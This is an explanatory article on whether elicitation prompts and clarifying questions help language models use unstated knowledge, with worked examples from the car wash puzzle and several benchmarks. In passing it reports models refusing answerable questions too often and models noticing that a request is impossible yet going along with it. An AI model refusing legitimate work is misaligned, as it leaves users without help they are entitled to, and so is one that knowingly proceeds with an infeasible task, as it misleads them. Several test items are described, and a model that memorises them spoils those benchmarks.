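# Limits of prompting language models to use unstated knowledge and to ask clarifying questions

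## What an instruction in a prompt can and cannot add

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, and this training sets the values of billions of numbers called weights. The weights determine how probable each next word is after any given text. The text a person types to the model is called the prompt. In most products, a system prompt comes before it. The company running the product writes it once and uses it in every conversation, and users usually never see it.

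People often add a sentence such as "consider what is not stated", "you are an expert" or "ask me questions first" to a prompt. Such a sentence, called an elicitation prompt, states no fact about the task. It is meant to make the model use knowledge it already has or ask for what it lacks. Researchers have run many experiments on whether this works, but part of the answer can be reasoned out beforehand, because it depends on where the missing knowledge is.

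*The Fire Thief Is Also the Keeper* (2024) divides a typical prompt into an instruction ("Please diagnose based on the following symptoms") and information (this patient has had a fever of 39.5° for two days). Elicitation prompts contain only an instruction.

An instruction changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) describes a chatbot's answer as a random sample from the possible continuations of the prompt. If the prompt is a question about how many legs an ant has, most samples will contain the number 6. Changing the prompt changes the odds, sometimes in unwanted ways. For example, opening a prompt with the word "Elephant" five times shifts which "random" animals the model goes on to name, even if the prompt also includes an instruction to disregard the opening. An instruction can therefore make a previously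 unlikely answer likely, which may be very useful, but it leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot add a new fact to them.

### Where the missing knowledge lies

Sometimes a good answer needs a fact that the request does not state. The model may have the fact stored but fail to use it, the user or their organisation may have it, or none of them may have it.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the first case formally. It calls a piece of knowledge "prompt-agnostic" if the model gives the right answer with a probability above some threshold for every phrasing tried. If only some phrasings succeed, the knowledge is "prompt-sensitive", meaning that the weights contain it but the model's ability to produce it depends on the wording. Elicitation prompts apply to this second kind of knowledge, and the clearest example is a stored fact that a model fails to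 recall. The survey also distinguishes all possible phrasings from the limited set that anyone can test. One successful phrasing is therefore enough to show that the model has the knowledge, but however many phrasings fail, an untested one might still work.

If no phrasing succeeds but people do know the answer, the survey calls the knowledge unknown to that model. This includes specialist facts that the training text barely mentioned and, on a literal reading, details of a single case, such as the weight of one particular dog. The second kind matters more here because the remedy is so simple. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models hold back when they cannot answer, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner could supply the dog's weight in a few seconds, but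 the model cannot work it out from any amount of veterinary knowledge.

When neither the model nor the user knows a fact, asking the user wastes their time. The answer may be in an archive or on a web page, where someone has to look it up, or nobody may know it. Kirichenko and colleagues have a separate category for questions that would remain unanswerable however many details the user added.

Instructing a model to think harder rarely helps when it does not know the relevant fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models from several families on a bank of rarely mentioned facts and found that each model lacked between 67% and 93% of them, depending on the language. The models mostly lacked the same facts, so switching to another company's model seldom helped. Longer thinking (the reasoning text a model generates before its answer) did not help much either. At least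 98.8% of the thinking the models produced on facts they did not know came before a wrong answer.

### The limit on a generic instruction

A theorem establishes how much an instruction can help with facts that only the user knows. It uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If A and B are independent, their mutual information is zero.

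Let Z be the private fact, X the request and Y the model's answer. The fact may influence how the user words the request, and the request influences the answer. Assume that Z has no other route to Y: the weights contain nothing about this user, the instruction is the same for everyone, and the randomness in sampling is independent of Z. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X).

The proof is short. What X and Y together reveal about Z can be counted in two orders:

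I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

The second term on the left is the information the answer adds about Z for someone who has already read the request, which is zero by assumption. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(Z;X). This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists it among the properties that clash with intuition in machine learning, where processing data seems to get more out of it.

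Suppose a user wants a laptop and has a budget of 500, 900, 1,400 or 2,200 dollars, each equally likely, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Users with all four budgets ask "Which laptop should I buy?" in the same words, so the request contains no information about the budget, and I(Z;X) = 0. Whichever budget the model assumes, it is right one time in four. Adding "Think carefully about what I have not told you, including my budget" may lead the model to discuss money or recommend a sensible mid-range machine. But the added sentence is the same whatever the user's budget, so the model still matches the real budget one time in four. If the user replies "1,400" to a question, or pastes in an employer's purchasing rules that state the figure, the model's input then contains all 2 bits.

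The inequality is easy to over-read, in several ways.

The information in a request limits how well a model can do, but a model can perform well below that limit. Suppose there are four equally likely budgets, and buyers with the two larger ones mention video editing while the others mention email. The request now carries 1 bit about the budget. A model that recommends the same machine to everyone makes no use of that bit. An instruction to look for unstated requirements could recover it and raise the hit rate from a quarter to a half, but could not recover the second bit, because the request does not contain it.

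A model can also score well without knowing anything about the individual buyer. If 70 out of 100 laptop buyers had a budget of 900 dollars, a model that always assumed 900 would be right 70% of the time. An instruction that made the model favor typical values would then raise accuracy, even though the other 30 buyers would still get the wrong laptop. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the instruction had uncovered hidden needs.

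A model can give a useful answer without knowing a private fact such as the user's budget. If the user asks which laptop to buy, the model can recommend a good one at each of four prices and let the user choose. This is often the best reply. It works less well when the fact has hundreds of possible values, or when the model has to act rather than advise.

*Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) applies the same inequality to prompts and calls the result the Theorem of Irreversible Intent Loss. The theorem assumes a single turn with no memory or retrieval, a detail missing from the prompt, and no way to determine that detail from the rest of the prompt or the model's training. The third assumption nearly restates the conclusion, so the theorem is unsurprising. Peng's description of the failure is more useful. The model fills in the missing detail with a generic default, and the answer looks complete.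 For example, when asked for a competitive analysis without being told that the company sells to other businesses, it writes a polished one about the consumer market. In one of Peng's studies, human raters gave an average of 3.12 to answers of this sort that an automated judge had scored 5.0. This evidence comes from 60 outputs and a single author's series of papers, but it is a reason to distrust tests in which another model grades only how good an answer looks.

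The limit holds only under its assumptions. A web search, a memory of earlier conversations, an attached file or another turn of dialogue each opens a new route from Z to Y. The limit also doesn't rule out eliciting facts that the weights contain, since the weights are then a source.

In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) distinguish "knowledge generation" from "knowledge injection". In generation, the user treats the model as the authority and uses the prompt to draw out knowledge stored in the model. In injection, the prompt supplies outside evidence for the model to organise and explain. For example, a physician might provide the current evidence on a treatment and ask for an explanation that patients can follow. Telling a model to act as a cardiologist is not injection, because it adds no expertise the model lacked, though it may change the framing and even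 the content of a medical answer. Germani and Spitale do not reserve injection for experts, since a user without the evidence can have the system retrieve it from primary sources. Their argument is ethical, and they run no experiment. They probably also undervalue generation, given how much knowledge models have stored, but injection is the only option when the missing fact is private.

### When a question is worth asking

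If the user has the fact, the model can ask for it with a clarifying question. This helps when a request is ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has several readings with different right answers. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a question about "football", which means one sport to an American and another to most other people. An underspecified request has a clear meaning but leaves out something needed to fulfil it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to London", which doesn't specify price, departure time or layovers. Papers don't always separate the two consistently. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) classes "Who was the president?" as ambiguous, though it is missing a year. The model should ask which reading the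 user means when a request is ambiguous, and ask for the missing detail when it is underspecified.

Many requests have gaps that are not worth asking about. Decision theory has a way to calculate whether a question is worth asking, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) used a version of it to rank clarifying questions about incomplete posts, and Dong and colleagues apply it to current models. The value of a question is the average payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability, minus the expected payoff of the best action available now. The model should ask only if that value outweighs the time and effort the user would spend reading and replying.

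Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Acting now earns 0.5 on average, while acting after a truthful reply to a clarifying question earns 1. The question is therefore worth 0.5, and the model does better by asking if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. If one reading has a probability of 0.9, acting now earns 0.9 and the question is worth only 0.1. Dong and colleagues value a right answer at 10 for a medical diagnosis and 1 for guessing an animal. With a value of 10 and two equally likely readings, the question is worth 5. If both readings lead to the same action, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the model is about what the user meant.

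Whether the model should ask also depends on whether the user can object to its answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that most earlier work assumes the conversation ends once the model has answered. Suppose the user in the example above can instead correct a wrong answer, after which the model gets it right. If the correction subtracts k from the payoff, acting first earns 1 − k/2 on average, because half the answers need correcting. If the question subtracts c, asking first earns 1 − c. Asking first is now better only if c is less than half of k. A film recommendation can be corrected in four words, so the model should just answer, but k is enormous when the mistake is a deleted database.

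Both groups built systems that make this calculation while the model runs. Dong and colleagues' system matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On a benchmark of household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by around 6 points. Both systems are limited by their reliance on the language model's own probability estimates. If the model misses a possible reading of a request, the system will assign no value to asking about it.

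Whether a model should ask a question depends on how likely it is to guess wrong, how much a wrong guess would matter, and how much trouble the question would cause the user. These differ from request to request, but the instruction "ask me questions first" stays the same, so it can work only if the model weighs them itself.

### Precision, recall and requests that need no question

Recall and precision show whether a model asks clarifying questions when they are needed and not otherwise. Recall is the share of requests needing a clarifying question for which the model asks one. Precision is the share of the model's questions that were needed.

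Suppose 20 of 100 requests lack an essential fact. Under one instruction, the model asks a question every time, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. Under another, it asks 15 times, and 12 of those requests do lack a fact, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 80%. Most people would prefer to work with the second. But if the test included only the 20 incomplete requests, the first instruction would score better. Its recall would still be 100%, compared with 60% for the second, and precision would be 100% for both because every request needs a question.

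A fair test must therefore include cases where the instruction should change nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues made such cases for mathematics by keeping each original problem and adding a copy without the context needed to solve it. These cases are also needed when the instruction is meant to change the model's answer rather than make it ask a question. For example, an instruction that gets a model to recommend driving to the car wash, because the car has to be there, should not also make it recommend driving to the bakery next door.

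Experiments with such controls often find that an instruction changes a model's behaviour more than it improves its judgement. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's next message at many points in real emotional-support conversations, then compared it with what the human supporter had written. Without special instructions, 11% of the model's messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 28% of the humans'. An instruction to ask when appropriate raised the model's share to 42%. Questions checking what the other person had meant rose from none to about 1%, and their placement agreed with the humans' slightly less than chance would produce. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting brought minimal gains in agreement. That seems to slightly understate the gain for follow-up questions. The model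 asked too many of them, but their placement matched the humans' better than before, with agreement beyond chance rising from 12 to 26 on a scale on which two humans reached 36.

Later results are similarly mixed. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a prompted model asked too many questions on one dataset and often answered directly on another, though on both it answered directly more often when the question was unambiguous. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) compared light prompting methods on two models and found that one method helped more users reach the right answer, while another mainly reduced the number of turns.

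### Why models answer instead of asking

Without an instruction to ask clarifying questions, models mostly answer. The usual explanation is that training rewards answering. After the first stage of training, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows such a model completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then rambling about the governor of Florida, while a model with further training replies in one sentence. In part of that further training, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Annotators who see only one turn tend to prefer a full answer to a clarifying question, because the question has not yet led to anything useful.

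Zhang and colleagues write that they "speculate" this. Su and Cardie state it more firmly but did not train any models to test it.

The most direct evidence comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who trained a small open model on preference data and measured it at ten points during training. The longer the model was trained, the less its timing of questions and acknowledgements matched that of human supporters, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. In the preference data itself, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. These preferences were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about human annotators. Follow-up questions became less frequent, but clarifying questions did not. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% before preference training and 0.9% after, too few to draw a conclusion from. Models that other researchers had trained on human feedback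 did show an average drop in questions and acknowledgements combined.

Zhang and colleagues instead let simulated users reply to the model's question and assigned preferences according to the final answer. After this training, a Llama 2 model asked for clarification on 56% of questions, up from about 12%, and its answers improved. Rewarding the outcome one turn later can therefore teach a model to ask. The reward also affects how often a model declines to answer. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without a penalty for declining answerable questions declined far too many of them. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a writing task from 0.50 to 0.65, while training it to imitate example conversations lowered the score to 0.46.

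Annotators' taste may matter less than training on problems that always have an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues followed an open model through its training stages and found that further training as a whole made it better at withholding answers, except when the context lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, did harm. Models with extra training in reasoning withheld answers 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise saw fewer questions as they increased reasoning effort. In both explanations the cause is the reward, and there is good evidence that rewards can make a model ask more or less often. Whether they explain the behavior of the commercial models most people use is much less certain, since outsiders cannot rerun that training with a different reward.

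## The car wash question and the STAR prompt

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking.

The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question leaves this condition unstated, but any large model has been trained on a great deal of text about cars and car washes, so the knowledge is in its weights. An elicitation prompt is therefore about as likely to work here as it ever will be. The question also doesn't mention where the car is, but the choice between walking and driving implies that it is at home, since the user could hardly drive it to the car wash if it were already there.

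The puzzle resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions in formal logic needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, and nobody can list all of that. Nobody writes down that walking to the car wash moves the owner but leaves the car in the driveway, because it is so obvious.

### Opper's test of 53 models

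In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports the results of a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service. Opper put the car wash question to 53 models without a system prompt. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field for its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose to drive. Opper then ran each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

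The models' reasons are more informative than the totals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the relevant fact when it wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it still chose to walk. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose to drive on its first try, but without using that fact. Its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

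For comparison, the firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by the article's own scores it beats only 46. The human score is lower than most people would guess, and some respondents probably tapped a button without reading closely.

Opper ran this test itself, and its article recommends tools that Opper sells for adding context to prompts. But readers can download the data from every run, so the counts are easier to trust than the case for buying the tools.

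### Jo's first study

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Its prompt includes STAR, a four-step scheme for answering interview questions: Situation, Task, Action and Result. Jo tested whether these steps would also correct the model's answer to the car wash question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) summarises that first study and partly corrects it. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away. The first study's abstract names the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the follow-up gives the full identifier, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, so the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

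| Prompt | Correct answers out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0 | 0% |
| Role only | 0 | 0% |
| Role and user profile | 6 | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 17 | 85% |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 | 95% |
| All layers, including retrieved text | 20 | 100% |

In the STAR version Jo prints, the role text describes the model as an expert advisor and includes the instruction to "consider all relevant factors". This is a typical elicitation prompt, and the role on its own produced no correct answers.

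The STAR prompt has the model write down the situation, the task, the action that would accomplish it, and the result, but it adds no facts about cars. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car washed, "drive" becomes a more likely continuation. According to Jo, STAR makes the model state the goal before it recommends anything, which brings the unstated condition into the text.

The user profile differs in that it supplies information. *The Car Wash Problem*, Wang's informal replication posted on a forum, describes a profile of a suburban user whose 2022 Honda Civic is in the driveway. If Jo's profile had the same content, the model was given the car's location and still answered correctly only six times in 20.

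Twenty trials are enough to establish the jump from 0 to 17 but too few to rank the better prompts. The 95% confidence interval around 17 out of 20 runs from about 64% to 95%, so the further gains to 19 and 20 could easily be chance.

Wang ran five of the six prompts on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, with thinking switched on. The model answered correctly in 15 of 20 trials without a system prompt, 5 with the role alone, 4 with role and STAR, 16 with role and profile, and 20 with all layers. In some failed STAR trials, the model wrote that the task was "to get to the car wash", which leaves out the car, and STAR can't help if the model fills in the wrong goal.

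This is weak evidence, because Wang lists the model itself as a co-author and the analysis of its reasoning looks unreliable. Only 5% of the no-prompt traces supposedly identified that the car must be at the car wash, although 75% of the answers were right. Still, it's a reason not to assume that a prompt that fixes one model's answers will help another model.

### STAR inside a longer prompt

By March 2026, InterviewMate's prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, and the product was telling Jo to walk. The prompt still contained the STAR steps, so Jo tested it against the original ten-line prompt on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in 20 of 20 trials, and in 100 of 100 when Jo repeated the test. With the long prompt, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials that used a profile of someone applying to Anthropic, and in 6 of 20 that used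 a profile of someone applying to OpenAI.

Jo blames the order in which the model writes. The long prompt contains the instruction "Lead with specifics, not generalities", length limits, and rules about exact numbers. Jo argues that such instructions make the model open with a conclusion, so the STAR steps come too late, after the model has already written "walk" and tends to continue in a way that fits. Jo supports this with an answer from a separate manual test. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving.

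Jo cites 2024 work by Tam and colleagues in which strict output formats lowered reasoning performance by 10 to 30%, possibly because they force an answer before the reasoning is finished. The same explanation is plausible here, but Jo's own data only partly support it. If the model committed too early and then reasoned well, its answers should mention the condition after the wrong recommendation. None of the 20 answers with the Anthropic profile did. Seven answers with the OpenAI profile mentioned the condition, but two of those counted as correct, so at most five of the 40 long-prompt answers resemble the manual test.

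Jo did not rerun the trials without "Lead with specifics", which would have been the most direct check. The phrase reads more naturally as a request for concrete details than for the conclusion first. Both profiles shared it, so it cannot by itself explain why one scored 0 and the other 6. The long prompt differs from the short one in many other ways. It gives the model the role of a job candidate, sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, and places STAR in the middle of other instructions. Any of these differences could be responsible.

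Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so STAR may have contributed little to its perfect score. Jo also did not test the long prompt without STAR, which would show whether the steps had any effect there. The tests ran with the model's thinking switched off, and a model that reasons privately before it answers might be less sensitive to instructions about how to begin its answer. All of these results come from one author, one question and one family of models.

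The follow-up shows that the same four steps can accompany a perfect score in one prompt and complete failure in another. Jo therefore withdraws the first study's suggestion that its results validated InterviewMate's design. Anyone adding an elicitation prompt to a product should test it inside the full system prompt.

### How much the unstated condition counts

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't reveal whether a model ignores the unstated condition or gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues looked for the difference in seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so that researchers can read off exact probabilities. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" where its answer would begin, and computed

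s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

A positive score favours walking over driving, and a negative one the reverse. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 for walking) and 13.8 (about a million to one). The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control they asked the same thing about a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score should be negative at every distance. If the need for the car were only one consideration among others, the car wash curve should look like the coffee curve moved down by some amount δ:

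s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

The results fit the second description better.

| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | Favours driving to car wash from | Favours driving to coffee from | Average shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km | −7.1 |
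| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never within 100 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | −2.5 |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's odds in favour of walking over driving are about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. Changing the purpose of the trip from coffee to the car wash therefore raises the odds of driving more than 30 times, but the model still recommends walking.

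A correct answer to this question is weak evidence of how much weight a model gives to the unstated condition. Qwen3-4B has the largest shift but still gets the question wrong, because it starts with a very strong preference for walking. GPT-OSS-120B gets it right with one of the smaller shifts, because it barely prefers walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

The pattern held for two similar errands, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. Across all 21 combinations of model and errand, the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80. Any two curves that fall with distance will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The shift isn't very constant either. For Qwen3-8B it is −8.8 at 10 metres and −4.9 on average. The sign of the score is better evidence. Six models favoured walking to the car wash at short distances and switched to driving only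 somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so their answer depended on distance when it should not have.

The case against GPT-OSS-120B is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't treat the condition as decisive either, because its score also changes with distance. But its car wash score is negative at every distance, and a sensible person too would be surer about driving if the car wash were 50 kilometres away, because there would be two reasons to drive instead of one.

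A bigger limitation is that the models had no chance to write anything before answering. Qwen3-14B favoured walking in all six phrasings here, yet it was right 75% of the time in Wang's trials, with thinking on and no system prompt. GPT-OSS-120B was right in all six phrasings here but only one out of ten times in Opper's test. The wording and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but the sweep seems to measure which answer a model favours before it reasons, and reasoning can change that answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This is probably why a prompt like STAR can matter so much. If the condition already makes the model more likely to choose driving, a sentence that restates the goal may be enough to change the answer.

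### Requests that cannot be carried out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) uses the term "salience bias" for the tendency to follow prominent details, such as a distance or a price, and overlook what the task requires. The paper introduces a test of 1,145 requests, each based on something impossible. In one, a user asks how many trips it will take to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. In another, a user asks how much change a shopper will get after paying a supermarket in amusement-park tokens. To succeed, a model has to point out the problem instead of doing the calculation.

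The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models stayed below 30%. These rates are low by design, because Wu and colleagues used models' responses to rewrite the requests and kept versions that models got wrong. That selection used responses from four of the 12 tested models. The percentages therefore don't measure how often people will encounter such failures in ordinary use.

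In many failures, the model recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models, removed the surrounding story and asked only whether the requested action was possible. The models then answered correctly at least 90% of the time. When they kept the story but added a soft hint to check feasibility first, three of the models succeeded in 89.6% to 98.8% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 60.1%.

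Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and fail to apply it. This is convincing for the cases they re-tested, but their selection of cases nearly guaranteed it, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The re-test left out the answers that never raised the problem, which made up between 29% and 60% of all responses, depending on the model. In some of those, the model may have lacked the knowledge.

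The study also tested three instructions on the full set of requests with two models. The most effective one told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic real-world requirements, and to stop if they did not. It raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. A stricter version, which required a one-sentence verdict on feasibility first, raised the rates to only 43.8% and 32.1%. With that version, GLM-5.1 failed to raise the problem in only 0.2% of cases, so in most of its failures it noticed the problem but did not handle it correctly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rigid format produced a perfunctory verdict that did not affect the rest of the answer.

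These gains are large, even though the instructions contain no facts about funnels or tokens. But every request in the test is impossible, so without controls the test can't show whether the instructions also make models reject reasonable requests. This is a concern because when Li and colleagues tried related prompts on paired questions with and without an unstated condition, only one of 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement in telling the two apart.

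### Results for newer models

Some models now reliably answer questions like the car wash one, and others do not. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on 16 everyday scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 69%, GPT-5.4 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

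The original car wash question has become a poor test because it is famous, and a model that has read about it can give the right answer from memory. On a page that Opper published by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast both chose to drive, and one answer on the page cited other models' success on the test as a reason to drive. Less familiar errands, like the one with the tyres, are now a better test.

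## Facts a model has stored but fails to recall

The car wash puzzle depends on a fact that every large model has stored. Most questions depend on less familiar facts, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the weights lack the fact or the model failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models to distinguish these two causes. In the strongest models, most errors were recall failures, which is the best reason to expect better elicitation can help.

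### How to tell whether a model has stored a fact

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored a fact by looking at its behaviour. They take facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers very probably include in their training text. One page explains that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers give the model this page up to the word "bassist" and have it continue. If it writes "Bobby Paterson", it has reproduced the fact in the context where that fact probably appeared during training. A second version keeps the text but ends with a question, because chat models don't always continue a text in the expected way.

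The model takes each test eight times with thinking switched off, so that it has little chance to work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues then compute

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and count the fact as stored if g is above 0.5 on either version. They set a higher bar for knowing a fact. The model must score above 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions that come without the surrounding text. Two of them ask, in different words, for the bassist who formed Love and Money, and the other two ask for the band that Paterson formed. Calderon and colleagues ask these questions with and without thinking, which sorts the facts into five profiles.

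| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The last profile covers facts that the model may have deduced or guessed, and perhaps some stored facts that the storage test missed.

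The standard for recall is stricter than the standard for storage, which exaggerates recall failure. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 75% of the time. Calderon and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that one success is enough to show storage, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. The stricter standard explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5 knew only 82.9% of its stored facts even on just the two questions that follow the page's own order.

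A model might also guess a name from the hundred or so words before it, which would inflate the figures for stored facts. The researchers used a language model to discard facts that the context gave away, but this filter probably misses some.

### How much the models had stored and how much they recalled

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of stronger models' errors.

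Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors, affecting up to 40% of all facts without thinking and 33% with it.

These figures also suggest how much an elicitation prompt could achieve. Across the strongest models, between 10% and 20% of the facts were accessible only with thinking, so an instruction that started a model thinking could improve recall a lot. But models such as GPT-5 think by default, so an added sentence could help only with the remaining 11–12% of facts, which the models failed to recall even with thinking.

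### Popularity and direction

Models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled the rare ones much less often. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

A page usually states a fact in one order, and models recall the fact less often when a question reverses that order. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Earlier researchers named this the reversal curse and often took it to mean that the model had learned the link in only one direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the page's order and 74% when the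 order was reversed. But in multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine of them. The models could therefore recognise answers they failed to produce.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded close to the Wikipedia text with more naturally worded ones in 104 tests, and found no significant effect in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. These tests compare overall success rates, so phrasing may still matter for a single fact. Still, the result is discouraging for users who hope to retrieve stored facts by rewording their questions. Including the surrounding text from the page did help models recall the facts, but a user who has that text seldom needs to ask.

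### Scoring answers from inside the model

To produce each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these states contain more knowledge than the model's output shows. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state after a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The training questions were separate from the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the tested facts from them.

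The test used about 1,700 questions and three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the reference answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

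They calculated K with scores from the probe and with three kinds of score from the model's output. Two were based on the probability that the model writes the answer, and the third was the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

One question put to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same number.

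| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
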